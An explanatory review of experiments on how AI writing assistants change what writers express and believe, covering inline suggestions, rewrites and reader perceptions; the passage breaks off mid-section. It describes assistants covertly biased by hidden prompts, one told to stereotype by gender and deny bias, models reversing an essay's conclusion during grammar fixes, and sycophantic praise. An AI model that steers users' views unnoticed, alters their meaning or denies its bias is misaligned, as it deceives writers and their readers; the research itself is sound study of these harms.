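# How Writing with AI Changes What People Believe

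## What it means for a writing assistant to influence belief

A writing assistant is a tool that helps people write using a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Some are built into email programs and word processors. Others, like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are chatbots that people can give a draft or a question. Their makers promise speed and cleaner prose, but the text they produce also favours one side or includes one example rather than another, and a person who works with it may form a different opinion than she would have alone. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, found such shifts with an assistant they had set up to favour one side of a question.

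### How many people write with a model

The largest set of usage figures is for ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists at OpenAI and Harvard, found that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. The economists used automated tools to sort conversations by topic, and nearly 80% involved writing, practical guidance or searching for information. A year later, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported more than 1 billion users and found that the same three topics were still the most common.

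*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) describes writing as the most common use of language models. That is true at work, where writing accounted for 40% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025, according to the passage of the study that National Review reproduced. It is doubtful for use overall. The United Nations University reports in *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* that writing fell from 36% to 24% of all messages in the year to mid-2025, though the total number of messages was growing fast.

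Surveys also cover people who use other products. Ipsos (2026), polling 2,021 US adults for the research group Epoch AI in March, found that about half had used an AI service in the past week. Of those users, 59% had at some point written or edited text with one and 53% had brainstormed with one. So roughly three in ten US adults were current users who had written or edited text with AI. That number has probably grown, since Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* found that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. Another survey gives a hint of how closely people check what they get. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), which surveyed 1,106 employed adults in July, found that workers kept 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. That figure covers ten kinds of work task,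 including data analysis, so the figure for prose alone could be different.

### Four ways of taking part

Inline suggestions appear at the cursor while a person types. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, a pause of three quarters of a second triggered a request to the model, and about a second and a half after the pause began, grey text gradually appeared after the writer's last word. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another suggestion, or keep typing. She therefore had to keep judging suggested text, often before she had decided what she would have written herself. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) call inline suggestions the most common way for AI suggestions to enter people's writing. The Ipsos figures fit that claim poorly, since 27% of users reported using AI inside another app and 75% reported typing a prompt,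 but many people may not think of autocomplete as an AI service.

When a person asks an assistant to rewrite her text, she has already formed her position and put it into words. She may or may not compare the revision with her original. In the 2025 study, about two thirds of the writing messages sent to ChatGPT were requests to change text the user supplied, a category that includes translation and critique as well as editing.

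In drafting, the model writes the first full version from a person's notes or just a topic, and the person then directs and corrects it. *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024) compared this arrangement with the reverse. Some participants drafted an article and ChatGPT polished it, while others gave ChatGPT instructions for improving its own draft and made the final decision on what to include. The amount of direction people give varies widely. Anthropic (2026) found that the median chat conversation producing a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session producing one in Claude Code, a product people use for longer autonomous tasks, had a single human prompt.

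Finally, a person may use the assistant only to discuss her subject, asking for objections, an opinion, or criticism of a plan. She then writes the text herself, so she has to think about the assistant's ideas before any of them reach the page.

People mix these freely. When Abdulhai and colleagues gave 55 participants a model to use as they liked for an essay on whether money leads to happiness, some took ideas from it, some wrote an opening paragraph and had it finish the rest, and 12 refused to let it generate their essay at all. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, 2025) reviewed 109 papers and sorted writing support into structured guidance, guided exploration, active co-writing and critical feedback. That scheme sorts tools by their design, but for a question about belief, it matters more how far the writer had developed her own view before seeing the model's text.

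### What can change

Suppose a town council proposes closing a shopping street to cars, and a resident, Marta, writes to the local paper. She is in favour, rating the proposal 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. She is fairly sure of her view, and her reason is the air outside the primary school. An assistant could change the opinion her letter expresses, the attitude she reports, her confidence in that attitude, or her reasoning for it. Any of these can change without the others.

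Marta asks the assistant for a rewrite, and it changes "the council should close the street" to "the council may wish to consider its options". She is late for work and sends it. Readers would now call the letter neutral, but she would still answer 5, as firmly as before and for the same reason.

Or she rejects every suggestion, many of them about struggling shops, and sends her own words. That evening she answers 4 instead of 5. Her attitude has changed, but she is as sure of it as she was before, and if someone asks for her reasons, she can still name only the air by the school.

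In another version, she discusses the letter with a chatbot that heavily praises her argument. (Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for models' tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.) The letter, the 5 and the reason stay the same, but she would now give ten-to-one odds that closing the street is right, up from two-to-one before the conversation.

Her reasoning can also change on its own. She ends with the same position, the same 5 and the same odds, but now she wants the street closed because of accidents. A count of opinions would miss this change, but it affects what could later change her mind. A fleet of electric buses that cleaned up the air might once have done so, but now it won't.

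An experiment can detect only the changes it measures. To measure expressed opinion, Jakesch and colleagues split participants' posts into sentences and had crowd workers label each one as arguing that social media is good for society, bad, both or neither. When several workers labelled the same sentence, their labels agreed 84.1% of the time. To measure attitudes, the researchers surveyed participants after the task. Measuring confidence and reasoning requires separate questions, such as how sure a person is and what would change her mind.

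### Influence and learning

Jakesch and colleagues define social influence broadly as any shift in a person's thoughts, feelings, attitudes or behaviour resulting from interaction with others. Good teaching fits that definition, so concerns about influence need a narrower one. A change of mind is learning if a reason produced it, meaning that the person can restate the reason in her own words and would drop the new view if the reason proved wrong. Influence, in the narrower sense, is a change of mind that doesn't depend on a reason in this way.

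Two hypothetical writers, Ruth and Clare, both start out thinking that social media is bad for society. The assistant shows Ruth a suggestion about people with rare diseases who find one another online. She stops typing, remembers her cousin's support group, and decides that she had given this benefit too little weight. A week later she can explain the point to a friend without the text in front of her. Clare types "Social media is" and pauses to think. The assistant suggests "a powerful way of keeping people together" in grey text. The phrase is pleasant and fits the grammar, and she accepts it with one keystroke. Her next sentences have to follow from that one, and when a questionnaire arrives she answers that social media is good on the whole.

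If someone asks Clare why she holds her view, she can repeat a line from her post, so being able to give a reason is weak evidence of learning. A better test is to imagine that the assistant had suggested something else. A silly argument would not have changed Ruth's mind, whereas Clare would have accepted "a machine for driving people apart" as readily as the suggestion she received.

Experimenters can run something like this test by giving different people assistants that favour opposite sides, but the result is hard to interpret. Ruth would also have moved the other way if all the suggestions she saw had been good reasons for thinking social media harmful. When a question has sound arguments on both sides, a careful learner who sees only one side's arguments moves towards the view the assistant favours, and her data look just like Clare's. This is why Jakesch and colleagues' term for the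 kind of influence they study, latent persuasion, is useful. It means influence from a model that produces some opinions more often than others. Nobody needs to have written a persuasive message, and the model's developers may not know that it favours one side. Ruth can learn something true at every step and still end up with a one-sided view, because she didn't choose which truths she was shown.

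Suppose Clare's new opinion is correct and social media does more good than harm. She used to believe something false and now believes something true, so it isn't obvious what she has to complain about. It is also common to hold a belief without being able to defend it. Few people, for example, could set out the evidence that the Sun is about 150 million kilometres away.

Unlike someone who takes the Sun's distance from an encyclopedia, Clare doesn't know that she relied on anything. The encyclopedia's reader knows what she is relying on and has some grounds for trusting it. The writers whom Bhat and colleagues studied did not notice the assistant's influence, and they felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. Nothing prompts a writer in that position to ask whether her source is reliable. From her standpoint, being right was luck, because the same habit would have led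 her to the false view if the assistant had favored it.

Clare's true belief need not be luck from the developer's point of view. If assistants reliably leaned towards the truth, people like Clare would hold more true beliefs with them than without them, and someone who cared only about accuracy should welcome that. But these people would have no way of noticing when the assistant was wrong. So the distinction still applies in the hard case, but it identifies a weakness in how Clare holds her belief, and how much that weakness matters depends on how reliable the assistant is on the question at hand.

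### How experiments measure a shift

People who choose to write with an assistant differ from people who don't. They may be busier, or less sure of what they think. Simply comparing the two groups' opinions would not separate the effects of those differences from the effects of the assistant. Random assignment lets chance decide who gets which treatment, so such differences roughly even out in large groups. Jakesch and colleagues randomly assigned 1,506 people to write alone, with suggestions in favour of social media, or with suggestions against it.

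The participants who wrote alone are the control group. They show what opinions look like after the writing task itself, since composing five sentences on a question may shift a person's view even without an assistant. Comparing the two assisted groups with each other isolates the effect of the assistant's leaning, because both groups saw grey text on the screen and only what it argued was different.

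Random assignment guards against preexisting differences between groups only when the groups being compared are the ones that were randomly assigned. Abdulhai and colleagues randomly assigned 45 people to write without a model and 55 to write with one available, then divided the 55 by how much of their text they had generated with it. Because participants chose how much to use the model, a difference between the heavy users and the control group may partly reflect the kind of people who chose to use it heavily.

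Studies usually measure attitudes on rating scales, which differ from study to study. To compare results, researchers divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their group's average. The result is an effect size, written d. Suppose five people write alone and then answer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale, while five others write with an assistant and then answer 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The averages are 4 and 5. In each group, the distances from the average are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 10. Dividing 10 by 4, one fewer than the number of people in the group, gives 2.5. The square root of 2.5 is about 1.58, which is the standard deviation. So d = (5 − 4) / 1.58, or about 0.63.

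The effect size d depends on both the gap between the averages and the spread of answers within each group, because a one-point shift is more remarkable among people who nearly agree. If the first group had answered 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5 and the second 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, the averages would again be one point apart, but the standard deviation would be 0.71 and d would be 1.41.

If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.63 puts the average assisted writer above about 74% of the control group, and a d of 0.2 above about 58%. As a rough benchmark for psychology, *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups* cites a review by Gandhi and colleagues in which typical published effects, expressed as correlations, run from 0.13 to 0.19, and may be no larger than 0.10 after correcting for the tendency of striking results to get published. For two groups of equal size,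 those correlations correspond to a d of about 0.26 to 0.39, or 0.2 after the correction. The size of an effect alone doesn't show whether chance produced it. With five people in each group and answers as spread out as in the first example, a gap of a point or more would appear about one time in three even if the assistant had no effect, which is one reason to recruit hundreds.

Random assignment does not remove demand effects, the changes in answers that arise because participants guess what the experimenters want. Someone who has just spent ten minutes seeing grey text that praises social media, and is then asked whether social media is good for society, may work out what the study is about and give the answer that seems wanted. The control group saw no suggestions to guess from, so such answers are concentrated in the assisted groups, where they look the same as a change in attitude. Jakesch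 and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by not asking their central question straight after the writing task, though a participant who had guessed the study's purpose could still remember it a few minutes later. They also asked whether the assistant's suggestions had seemed reasonable and balanced. Participants who thought so had far fewer clues about which answer would please the experimenters.

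## When an assistant's edits change the opinion in the text

Marta's letter lost its position because she sent a softened rewrite. To tell whether assistants do this to real drafts, researchers need to know what the same person would have written without one. Abdulhai and colleagues studied this using new essays, essays that students had finished before ChatGPT existed, and reviews of scientific papers.

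### Essays and reviews written with a model

In one experiment, participants wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 who had access to a model, 27 used it heavily, meaning they generated at least 40% of their text with it. GPT-4o then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of control essays had been neutral, about 51% of heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as people who had written alone.

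Abdulhai and colleagues infer from this that the generated essays fail to convey their users' opinions. The experiment can't establish that, because people with no firm view on money may have been more willing to let the model write the essay. The questionnaire before the experiment covered writing habits and attitudes to AI, but not views on money. The transcripts do suggest a possible source of some of the neutrality. When one participant asked how money leads to happiness, the model began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted" and ended with other things that affect well-being.

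People who choose to use a model may differ from those who don't, but the older essays avoid this problem because people and models revised the same drafts. In 2021, 86 university students drafted opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original drafts and comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku), with instructions that ranged from fixing the grammar to expanding the argument.

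Some of the models' revisions changed an essay's conclusion. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. In its grammar revision, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, so the student's reason now supported the opposite of her conclusion. It also dropped the "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. From examples like this one, the researchers judged that the models were shifting the essays towards support for self-driving cars.

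People might take more care when their reputation is at stake. To check, Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, where a detection tool had classed 21% of reviews as AI-generated. They picked papers that had one human review and one generated review, about 9,000 of each. The generated reviews named clarity as a strength about a third less often and reproducibility more than twice as often. They also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, though the paper's abstract overstates the gap as a full point. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences in the papers as the cause, but reviewers who let a model write for them may also be more lenient or less interested.

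### How to measure a shift in meaning

Abdulhai and colleagues used sentence embeddings to measure how far the meaning of a whole set of essays had shifted, since individual examples show only that a conclusion can flip. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, usually several hundred, and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A common way to compare two lists is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, to compare (1, 2) and (2, 1), one multiplies the matching entries and adds the results to get 4, then divides by the product of the two vector lengths, √5 × √5 = 5, which gives a similarity of 0.8.

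The researchers reduced the essays' hundreds of dimensions to two using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the essays differ most. On the resulting plot, each revision is an arrow from the first draft to the second. The arrows for the students' own revisions were short and pointed in many directions. The arrows for the models' revisions were longer and mostly parallel, and they ended in a region that contained no human essay.

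The most striking claim is that even grammar edits shifted the essays, but the shift sizes in the paper's appendix make it look weaker. Under one embedding model, grammar edits made without the expert's comments shifted the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013. With the comments, the shifts were roughly three times as large, at 0.042 for GPT-5 mini and 0.033 for Gemini. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model that was also asked to fix the grammar had conflicting instructions. The paper's "minimal edits" condition is also misnamed, because its prompt asked the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length. It produced shifts several times larger than the grammar edits did. The evidence that models change a text substantially is therefore good for rewriting but much weaker for a plain request to correct mistakes.

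A small shift isn't very reassuring, though, because embeddings are poor at capturing the kind of change that reversed the student's argument. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a sentence about grant funding produced two versions with a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this weakness negation blindness. Arguments for and against the same claim also share much of their vocabulary, which *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) identifies as the main difficulty in searching for arguments on one side.

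The measure can also err in the other direction. If a model replaces "I" with "one" and adds formal connectives, the embedding may move even though the author's position hasn't changed. Abdulhai and colleagues found large changes of this kind when models revised the student essays, including 40 to 60% fewer pronouns, so some of the parallel movement in their plots probably reflects changes in style.

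Comparing each pair of texts on one specific quality avoids part of this problem. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to decide which of two versions stated its finding with more certainty. Five models paraphrased 397 sentences from scientific papers, and between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases differed from the original in certainty. Across the paper's rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. Human annotators agreed with one another only weakly about such pairs, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution, but random disagreement would not produce a consistent shift toward more certainty. Prompting the models to preserve certainty reduced the changes but did not eliminate them. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) similarly found that asking a model to keep the author's voice in personal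 stories made the changes smaller but left their direction largely the same.

A careful writer could compare the revision with her draft, but one small experiment suggests that a change in meaning is harder to spot when the rest of the text has also been reworded. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, changed one word in each of 80 passages, for example from "often" to "always", and asked four models whether the meaning had survived. When the rest of the passage had also been reworded, the models wrongly approved the change 23 to 60 percentage points more often. One model listed the switch from "often" to "always" as minor and approved the text. A checklist of things to compare, such as frequency and certainty, removed most of these errors. A writer checking a fluent revision of her own paragraph faces much the same task, though nobody has shown that people make the same errors,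 and the rewording in the experiment often introduced further changes in meaning.

### What readers concluded about the writers

A change that an embedding detects may make no difference to a reader, so Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had people read the texts in their study, *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They recruited 1,501 UK adults as writers and gave each of them three political propositions from a pool of 100, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. For each proposition, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A mid-2025 version of Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of three inputs: the rating alone, the bullet points, or the writer's full paragraph. The writers could edit the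 result until it reflected their opinion.

Writers edited the model's paragraph in 23% of cases, and most edits were minor. For explaining their opinion to someone, they preferred the model's version in 63% of cases and their own in about 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraphs, so convenience can hardly explain the choice.

A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that a model was involved. For the main comparison, the researchers kept the writers' edits and excluded cases in which writers preferred their own text. On 100-point scales, readers rated the assisted writers 4.5 points more politically extreme and 7.8 points more confident, and their paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. Readers also found the assisted writers friendlier, more optimistic and less angry, and pictured them as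 richer and better educated. The odds that readers placed them in a higher education bracket were about five times as great. Apparent confidence rose by 18.3 points for writers who had seemed unsure in their own paragraphs, but by only 2.6 points for those who already sounded confident, which made the assisted writers harder to tell apart.

Readers' impressions of the writers became less accurate when the writers had AI assistance. Röttger and colleagues found this by comparing the readers' ratings with what the writers had reported about themselves on the same questions. They needed this comparison because a difference between two paragraphs doesn't by itself show that readers misjudged anyone. A hesitant paragraph might come from a confident person who writes badly, in which case the model's edits would correct a false impression.

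The extra extremity in the UK study seems to contradict the neutral essays about money. A likely reason is that the models in the UK study always received the writer's position, even if only as a number, and could argue for it. Participants in the essay experiment could give the model just the question, and its answers to open questions tended to cover both sides. The studies also used different measures. Readers in the UK study judged how extreme a writer seemed, while GPT-4o judged whether essays in the other experiment took a side. If this explanation is right, assistants have no fixed tendency to moderate or polarise, and the effect depends on how much of their position writers supply. The amount of input also mattered within the UK study. Averaged over 20 scales, readers' impressions moved by 10.5 points when the model had seen only the rating and by 4.8 when it had the full paragraph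 and an instruction to rewrite it.

These impressions affected what readers did. In a follow-up study with real money, 802 readers entrusted an average of 1.56 pence more, out of 20, to writers of assisted paragraphs. In another, with 7,996 readers, assisted paragraphs shifted opinions by 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. This advantage was 2.87 points where the model had changed readers' impressions most and undetectable where it had changed them least. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the distortion caused the advantage. But the changes were largest for writers whose own paragraphs came across weakly, so part of the advantage may come from comparing competent text with poor text.

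### Stereotypes in students' career plans

An assistant can also change what a text implies about other people. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), 123 undergraduates read a short biography of a recent graduate and wrote a career plan for that person. Each biography came in two versions that differed only in the name and pronouns. About a third of the students wrote alone. Another third used a version of Meta's Llama model with hidden instructions to treat men as ambitious and women as supportive, suggest jobs to match, and deny any bias. The rest used the same model with instructions to go by experience and skills and avoid stereotyped jobs.

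The researchers counted the share of sentences that described the graduate as independent, goal-directed or successful. When students wrote alone, the share was 75% for men and 63% for women. With the biased assistant, it fell to 48% for women and barely changed for men. Students who used the biased assistant also recommended a job that matched the stereotype for the graduate's gender more often, in 71% of essays compared with 45% among students who wrote alone.

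None of the students reported noticing anything unusual, and those with the biased assistant rated its influence on their recommendation slightly lower than those with the neutral one did. This is partly because each student wrote about only one person, and recommending social work to a graduate who has volunteered is not odd. The bias is visible only when essays about Michael are compared with essays about Jennifer, and no student saw both.

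With the neutral assistant, the gap in how students described men and women shrank to 3 percentage points, and 39% of recommendations matched the stereotype. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a well-configured assistant may reduce people's existing stereotyping, but their data are too limited to show this. With about 20 essays about each gender in each condition, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, and the difference in job recommendations between this group and the students who wrote alone could easily be due to chance. "Neutral" is also a misleading label, because the assistant was explicitly told to avoid stereotypes, and most people use assistants without such instructions. It also leaned toward male-dominated occupations, which students who used it recommended to about 60% of graduates of either gender.

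An earlier experiment by Wambsganss and colleagues (2023) found no transfer of gender bias to students who wrote peer reviews in German with an assistant's help. Hossain and colleagues point out that the assistant's suggestions showed no measurable bias, so there was none to transfer. On that reading, the null result doesn't show that writers resist a biased assistant, and the two experiments agree. But an assistant's leaning doesn't always carry over into the text. In a 2026 study by Baumler and Daumé, also cited by Hossain and colleagues, suggestions that ran against gender stereotypes failed to remove them from the stories people wrote.

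### Endorsing a text and holding its opinion

In about a third of all cases in the UK study, writers said they preferred the model's paragraph because it reflected their opinion better than their own had. Taken at face value, this means the assistant helped them say what they meant. That is reasonable to believe, because people often recognise a good statement of their view that they could not have written themselves, which is why they sign petitions and share other people's articles. A hundred words written for a paid survey may also be a poor record of what someone thinks. The writers could also change anything they disagreed with.

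Signing a text commits a person to answering for it, just as a minister has to answer for the speechwriter's lines she delivers, whatever she privately thinks. But to hold the opinion in the text, she would have to express it in other settings, without the text, and be inclined to reject a text that said something else.

Several findings cast doubt on whether the writers' approval meets this standard. When the model had only a number from 0 to 100, it had to supply all the reasons itself, yet writers still preferred its paragraph more often than not. Most of them said they did not want AI to make their politics seem more extreme, but they accepted paragraphs that did. Röttger and colleagues then recruited another 669 writers and warned about half of them that AI tends to have this effect. The warned writers did not edit the model's text more or like it less than the others did.

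In a further experiment, the researchers had the model produce several candidate paragraphs and picked the one whose apparent stance was closest to the predicted stance of the writer's own text. This cut the added extremity by more than half. But the share of writers who preferred the model's version fell from 59% to 49%, when it should have risen if they were choosing the text that best captured their position. The selected paragraphs also seemed less clear and less confident, so writers may have missed those qualities rather than the extremity. Even so, if writers prefer a text because it is clear and confident, their preference is weak evidence that it says what they think.

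A defender of the assistant could reply that most people who support mandatory vaccination do so for one of a few familiar reasons, which a model could predict from a rating alone. The UK data could test this, because every writer listed their reasons before seeing the model's paragraph. If the paragraphs written from a rating alone mostly gave reasons the writers had already listed, they expressed the writers' own views. If they mostly gave other reasons and the writers approved the paragraphs anyway, the model had added something new, though the writers may have recognised those reasons as ones they had forgotten to list.

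A new experiment could vary the opinion in the text. Writers who rate their agreement at 60 would each receive one of three equally clear paragraphs, arguing for a position at 40, 60 or 80. Their approval would be evidence of their opinions if they approved the paragraph at 60 and corrected those at 40 and 80, but almost no evidence if they approved all three at about the same rate.

Neither test can distinguish a writer who accepted a paragraph without believing it from one who came to believe it. Her text would be the same in both cases, and so would any mismatch with the rating she gave beforehand. Researchers would have to ask her later, without showing her the paragraph, what she thinks and why, and compare her answers with those of people who wrote without an assistant.

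## Experiments on writers' opinions after the task

Jakesch and colleagues made that comparison in 2023, though they asked participants what they thought but not why. Their 1,506 participants, all US adults from the recruitment site Prolific, replied to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. Of these, 507 wrote alone, 508 saw suggestions that praised social media and 491 saw suggestions that criticised it.

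The suggestions came from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The researchers' software put a hidden instruction before the participant's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. But when a participant argued firmly for the other side, the model continued her argument, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before her latest sentence. With both instructions, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested took the intended side, compared with 62% of its suggestions for finishing a sentence the participant had begun.

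### A large effect on the posts and a smaller one on attitudes

On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without help and 25% jointly with the model, and took the remaining 11.5% entirely from its suggestions. About one in four accepted none of the model's suggestions, and one in ten let it write more than three quarters of the post.

To compare the posts, the researchers scored the crowd workers' labels as 1 for good, −1 for bad, and 0 for both or neither. Each assisted group differed from the control group by about 0.29 in the direction of its assistant's view, an effect size of d = 0.5.

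The model's own text could account for much of that difference. The model wrote all or part of more than a third of the sentences, and most of its suggestions supported its side. If the accepted suggestions were as one-sided as the rest, and participants' other sentences matched the control group's, the model's text alone would have moved the average by 0.2 or a little more. The posts are therefore weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

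The survey after the task is better evidence. In the control group, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of people whose assistant had praised it. The difference in attitudes was d = 0.22. The critical assistant shifted attitudes in the other direction by d = 0.19. Each shift is less than half the effect on the posts and close to the corrected benchmark of 0.2 for psychology experiments. But these shifts came from a few minutes of writing, and the two assisted groups differed by about 0.4 standard deviations afterward.

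Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups valid without a first measurement, but it is impossible to tell which individuals changed their opinions. At the end of the study, they asked participants what they had believed before the task. Even these recollections leaned towards the assistant's side, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some people may have taken on a new view and then remembered holding it all along.

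This complicates every result that depends on whether participants agreed with their assistant. For example, people who said they agreed with it accepted more of its suggestions. Agreeing may have made them more willing to accept suggestions, or accepting suggestions may have led them to agree.

People paid a fixed sum for a short task also have a reason to accept whatever the assistant suggests. Participants earned $1.50 for about six minutes, and those who finished their posts in under 160 seconds showed the largest difference in expressed opinion, at 0.38. The difference was 0.20 (d = 0.34) for those who took four to six minutes. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that convenience contributed to the effect on the posts but doesn't explain all of it. This is plausible, but the comparison is partly circular because accepting suggestions saves time, so the fast group will contain many heavy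 users of the assistant whatever their motives.

### Measuring opinions weeks in advance

The 2023 experiment covered one topic and could not separate the effect of writing with an assistant from the effect of reading its arguments. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in Science Advances, dealt with both problems in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The researchers preregistered both experiments, recording their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards that favors their hypothesis.

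In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others saw inline suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing but got no help after that. Everyone then answered questions about testing mixed with questions on unrelated topics, which made the purpose of the study harder to guess.

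People who wrote with suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who wrote alone. The scale ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. If the standard deviation of the answers was between 1 and 1.5 points, the shift corresponds to an effect size (d) of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, which would be larger than the 2023 result.

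The list of arguments changed writers' opinions less than the suggestions did. This is evidence against the idea that the assistant influenced people only by telling them things they hadn't considered. It doesn't show that the act of writing made the difference, because one group read the arguments once, before starting, while the other saw new text whenever they paused to think. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concluded more cautiously that the added information does not fully explain the influence.

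The second experiment had 1,097 participants, who had given their opinions weeks earlier. Each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms, or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, made suggestions that favored the liberal side on some topics and the conservative side on others. A participant who typed "In my view," might see a suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment. Participants who wrote with the assistant shifted from their earlier opinions towards the side it favored, while the control group did not.

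This is the strongest evidence so far that inline suggestions can change the attitudes people report. The first measurement came too early for most people to remember their exact answer, so it is unlikely to have made them feel committed to it. It also avoids relying on people's recollections of their earlier views, which the assistant can distort. The assistant's side was sometimes liberal and sometimes conservative, so the result can't be due to essay writing generally pushing people towards one political camp.

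### Participants who accepted no suggestions

About 30% of the people who saw suggestions in the first experiment accepted none of them. Dolan writes that the shift in opinion occurred even among these people, which would mean that ignoring an assistant's suggestions doesn't prevent it.

In the same article, lead author Sterling Williams-Ceci made a weaker claim, that attitudes shifted "even including" people who accepted nothing. This describes the average over everyone, which could shift even if those people did not move at all. If the 30% who accepted nothing did not move and the other 70% moved by 0.64 points, the average shift would still be about 0.45 points.

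A separate analysis of the 30% who rejected every suggestion would help, but they selected themselves, like the heavy users in the essay experiment on money and happiness. They should be compared with the people in the control group who would also have rejected every suggestion, but nobody can identify those people. Comparing the 30% with the whole control group mixes the assistant's influence with whatever made them reject its suggestions.

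That error would probably hide a shift in opinion rather than produce a false one. In the 2023 data, people who said they had disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, the 30% were less favourable to testing from the start, so ending up more favourable than the control group would suggest that they had moved quite far. But other differences could have the opposite effect. For example, people who did well at school may be confident writers who don't want help, and may also like standardised tests.

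The second experiment allows a better comparison because it collected each person's opinion weeks before the task as well as after it. Some selection bias remains, because someone who had turned against the assistant's side in the intervening weeks, for reasons unrelated to the task, would be more likely to reject its suggestions.

Even a reliable shift in opinion among writers who accepted no suggestions would not show that merely seeing suggestions changes opinions. A writer can decline a suggestion and then make the same point in her own words, and the software would record that she had accepted nothing. To isolate the effect of seeing suggestions, researchers could randomly assign some people to an assistant whose suggestions can be read but not inserted, then check whether its arguments still appear in their essays.

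### What participants noticed

In the 2023 experiment, few people thought the assistant was one-sided. Among those who said they had already agreed with it, 10% denied that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those who had disagreed. Even in this group, more than half accepted the description, and only 15% doubted that the assistant was knowledgeable. Science News reports that about three quarters of people with an assistant in the 2026 study called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning participants about the bias did not reduce the shift in their opinions.

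The wording of the question probably makes participants look less aware of the suggestions' slant than they were. They had to judge whether the suggestions were reasonable and balanced in a single answer, so anyone who found them reasonable but one-sided had no good way to respond.

Most participants also denied that the assistant had affected them. In the 2023 study, 34% of those who said they had agreed with the assistant reported that it had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with about 20% of those who had disagreed. In the 2026 study, most participants rejected the idea that it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

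The averages don't establish that most of these people were wrong about themselves. On a scale with five answers, each person can only move by whole points, so an average shift of half a point could mean that half the participants moved by one point and the rest stayed where they were, or that one in four moved by two. In the first case, half of all participants would be right to say that the assistant hadn't changed their opinion, and in the second, three quarters would be. But the data do show that asking people whether they were influenced is not a reliable way to detect influence, because either too few people report it or the wrong people do. If a developer had asked these users whether the assistant was biased, their answers would have been reassuring, even though the researchers had deliberately biased it.

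### Evaluating job candidates

Jakesch and colleagues asked people about a public question on which many already had an opinion. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) studied opinions that people formed during the experiment, and hoped to use the assistant's influence for good. The 672 participants read the résumés of Jennifer and John, two equally qualified applicants for a job as a financial analyst. The résumés then disappeared, and participants wrote about 150 words on each applicant with an assistant that offered short phrases when they pressed a key.

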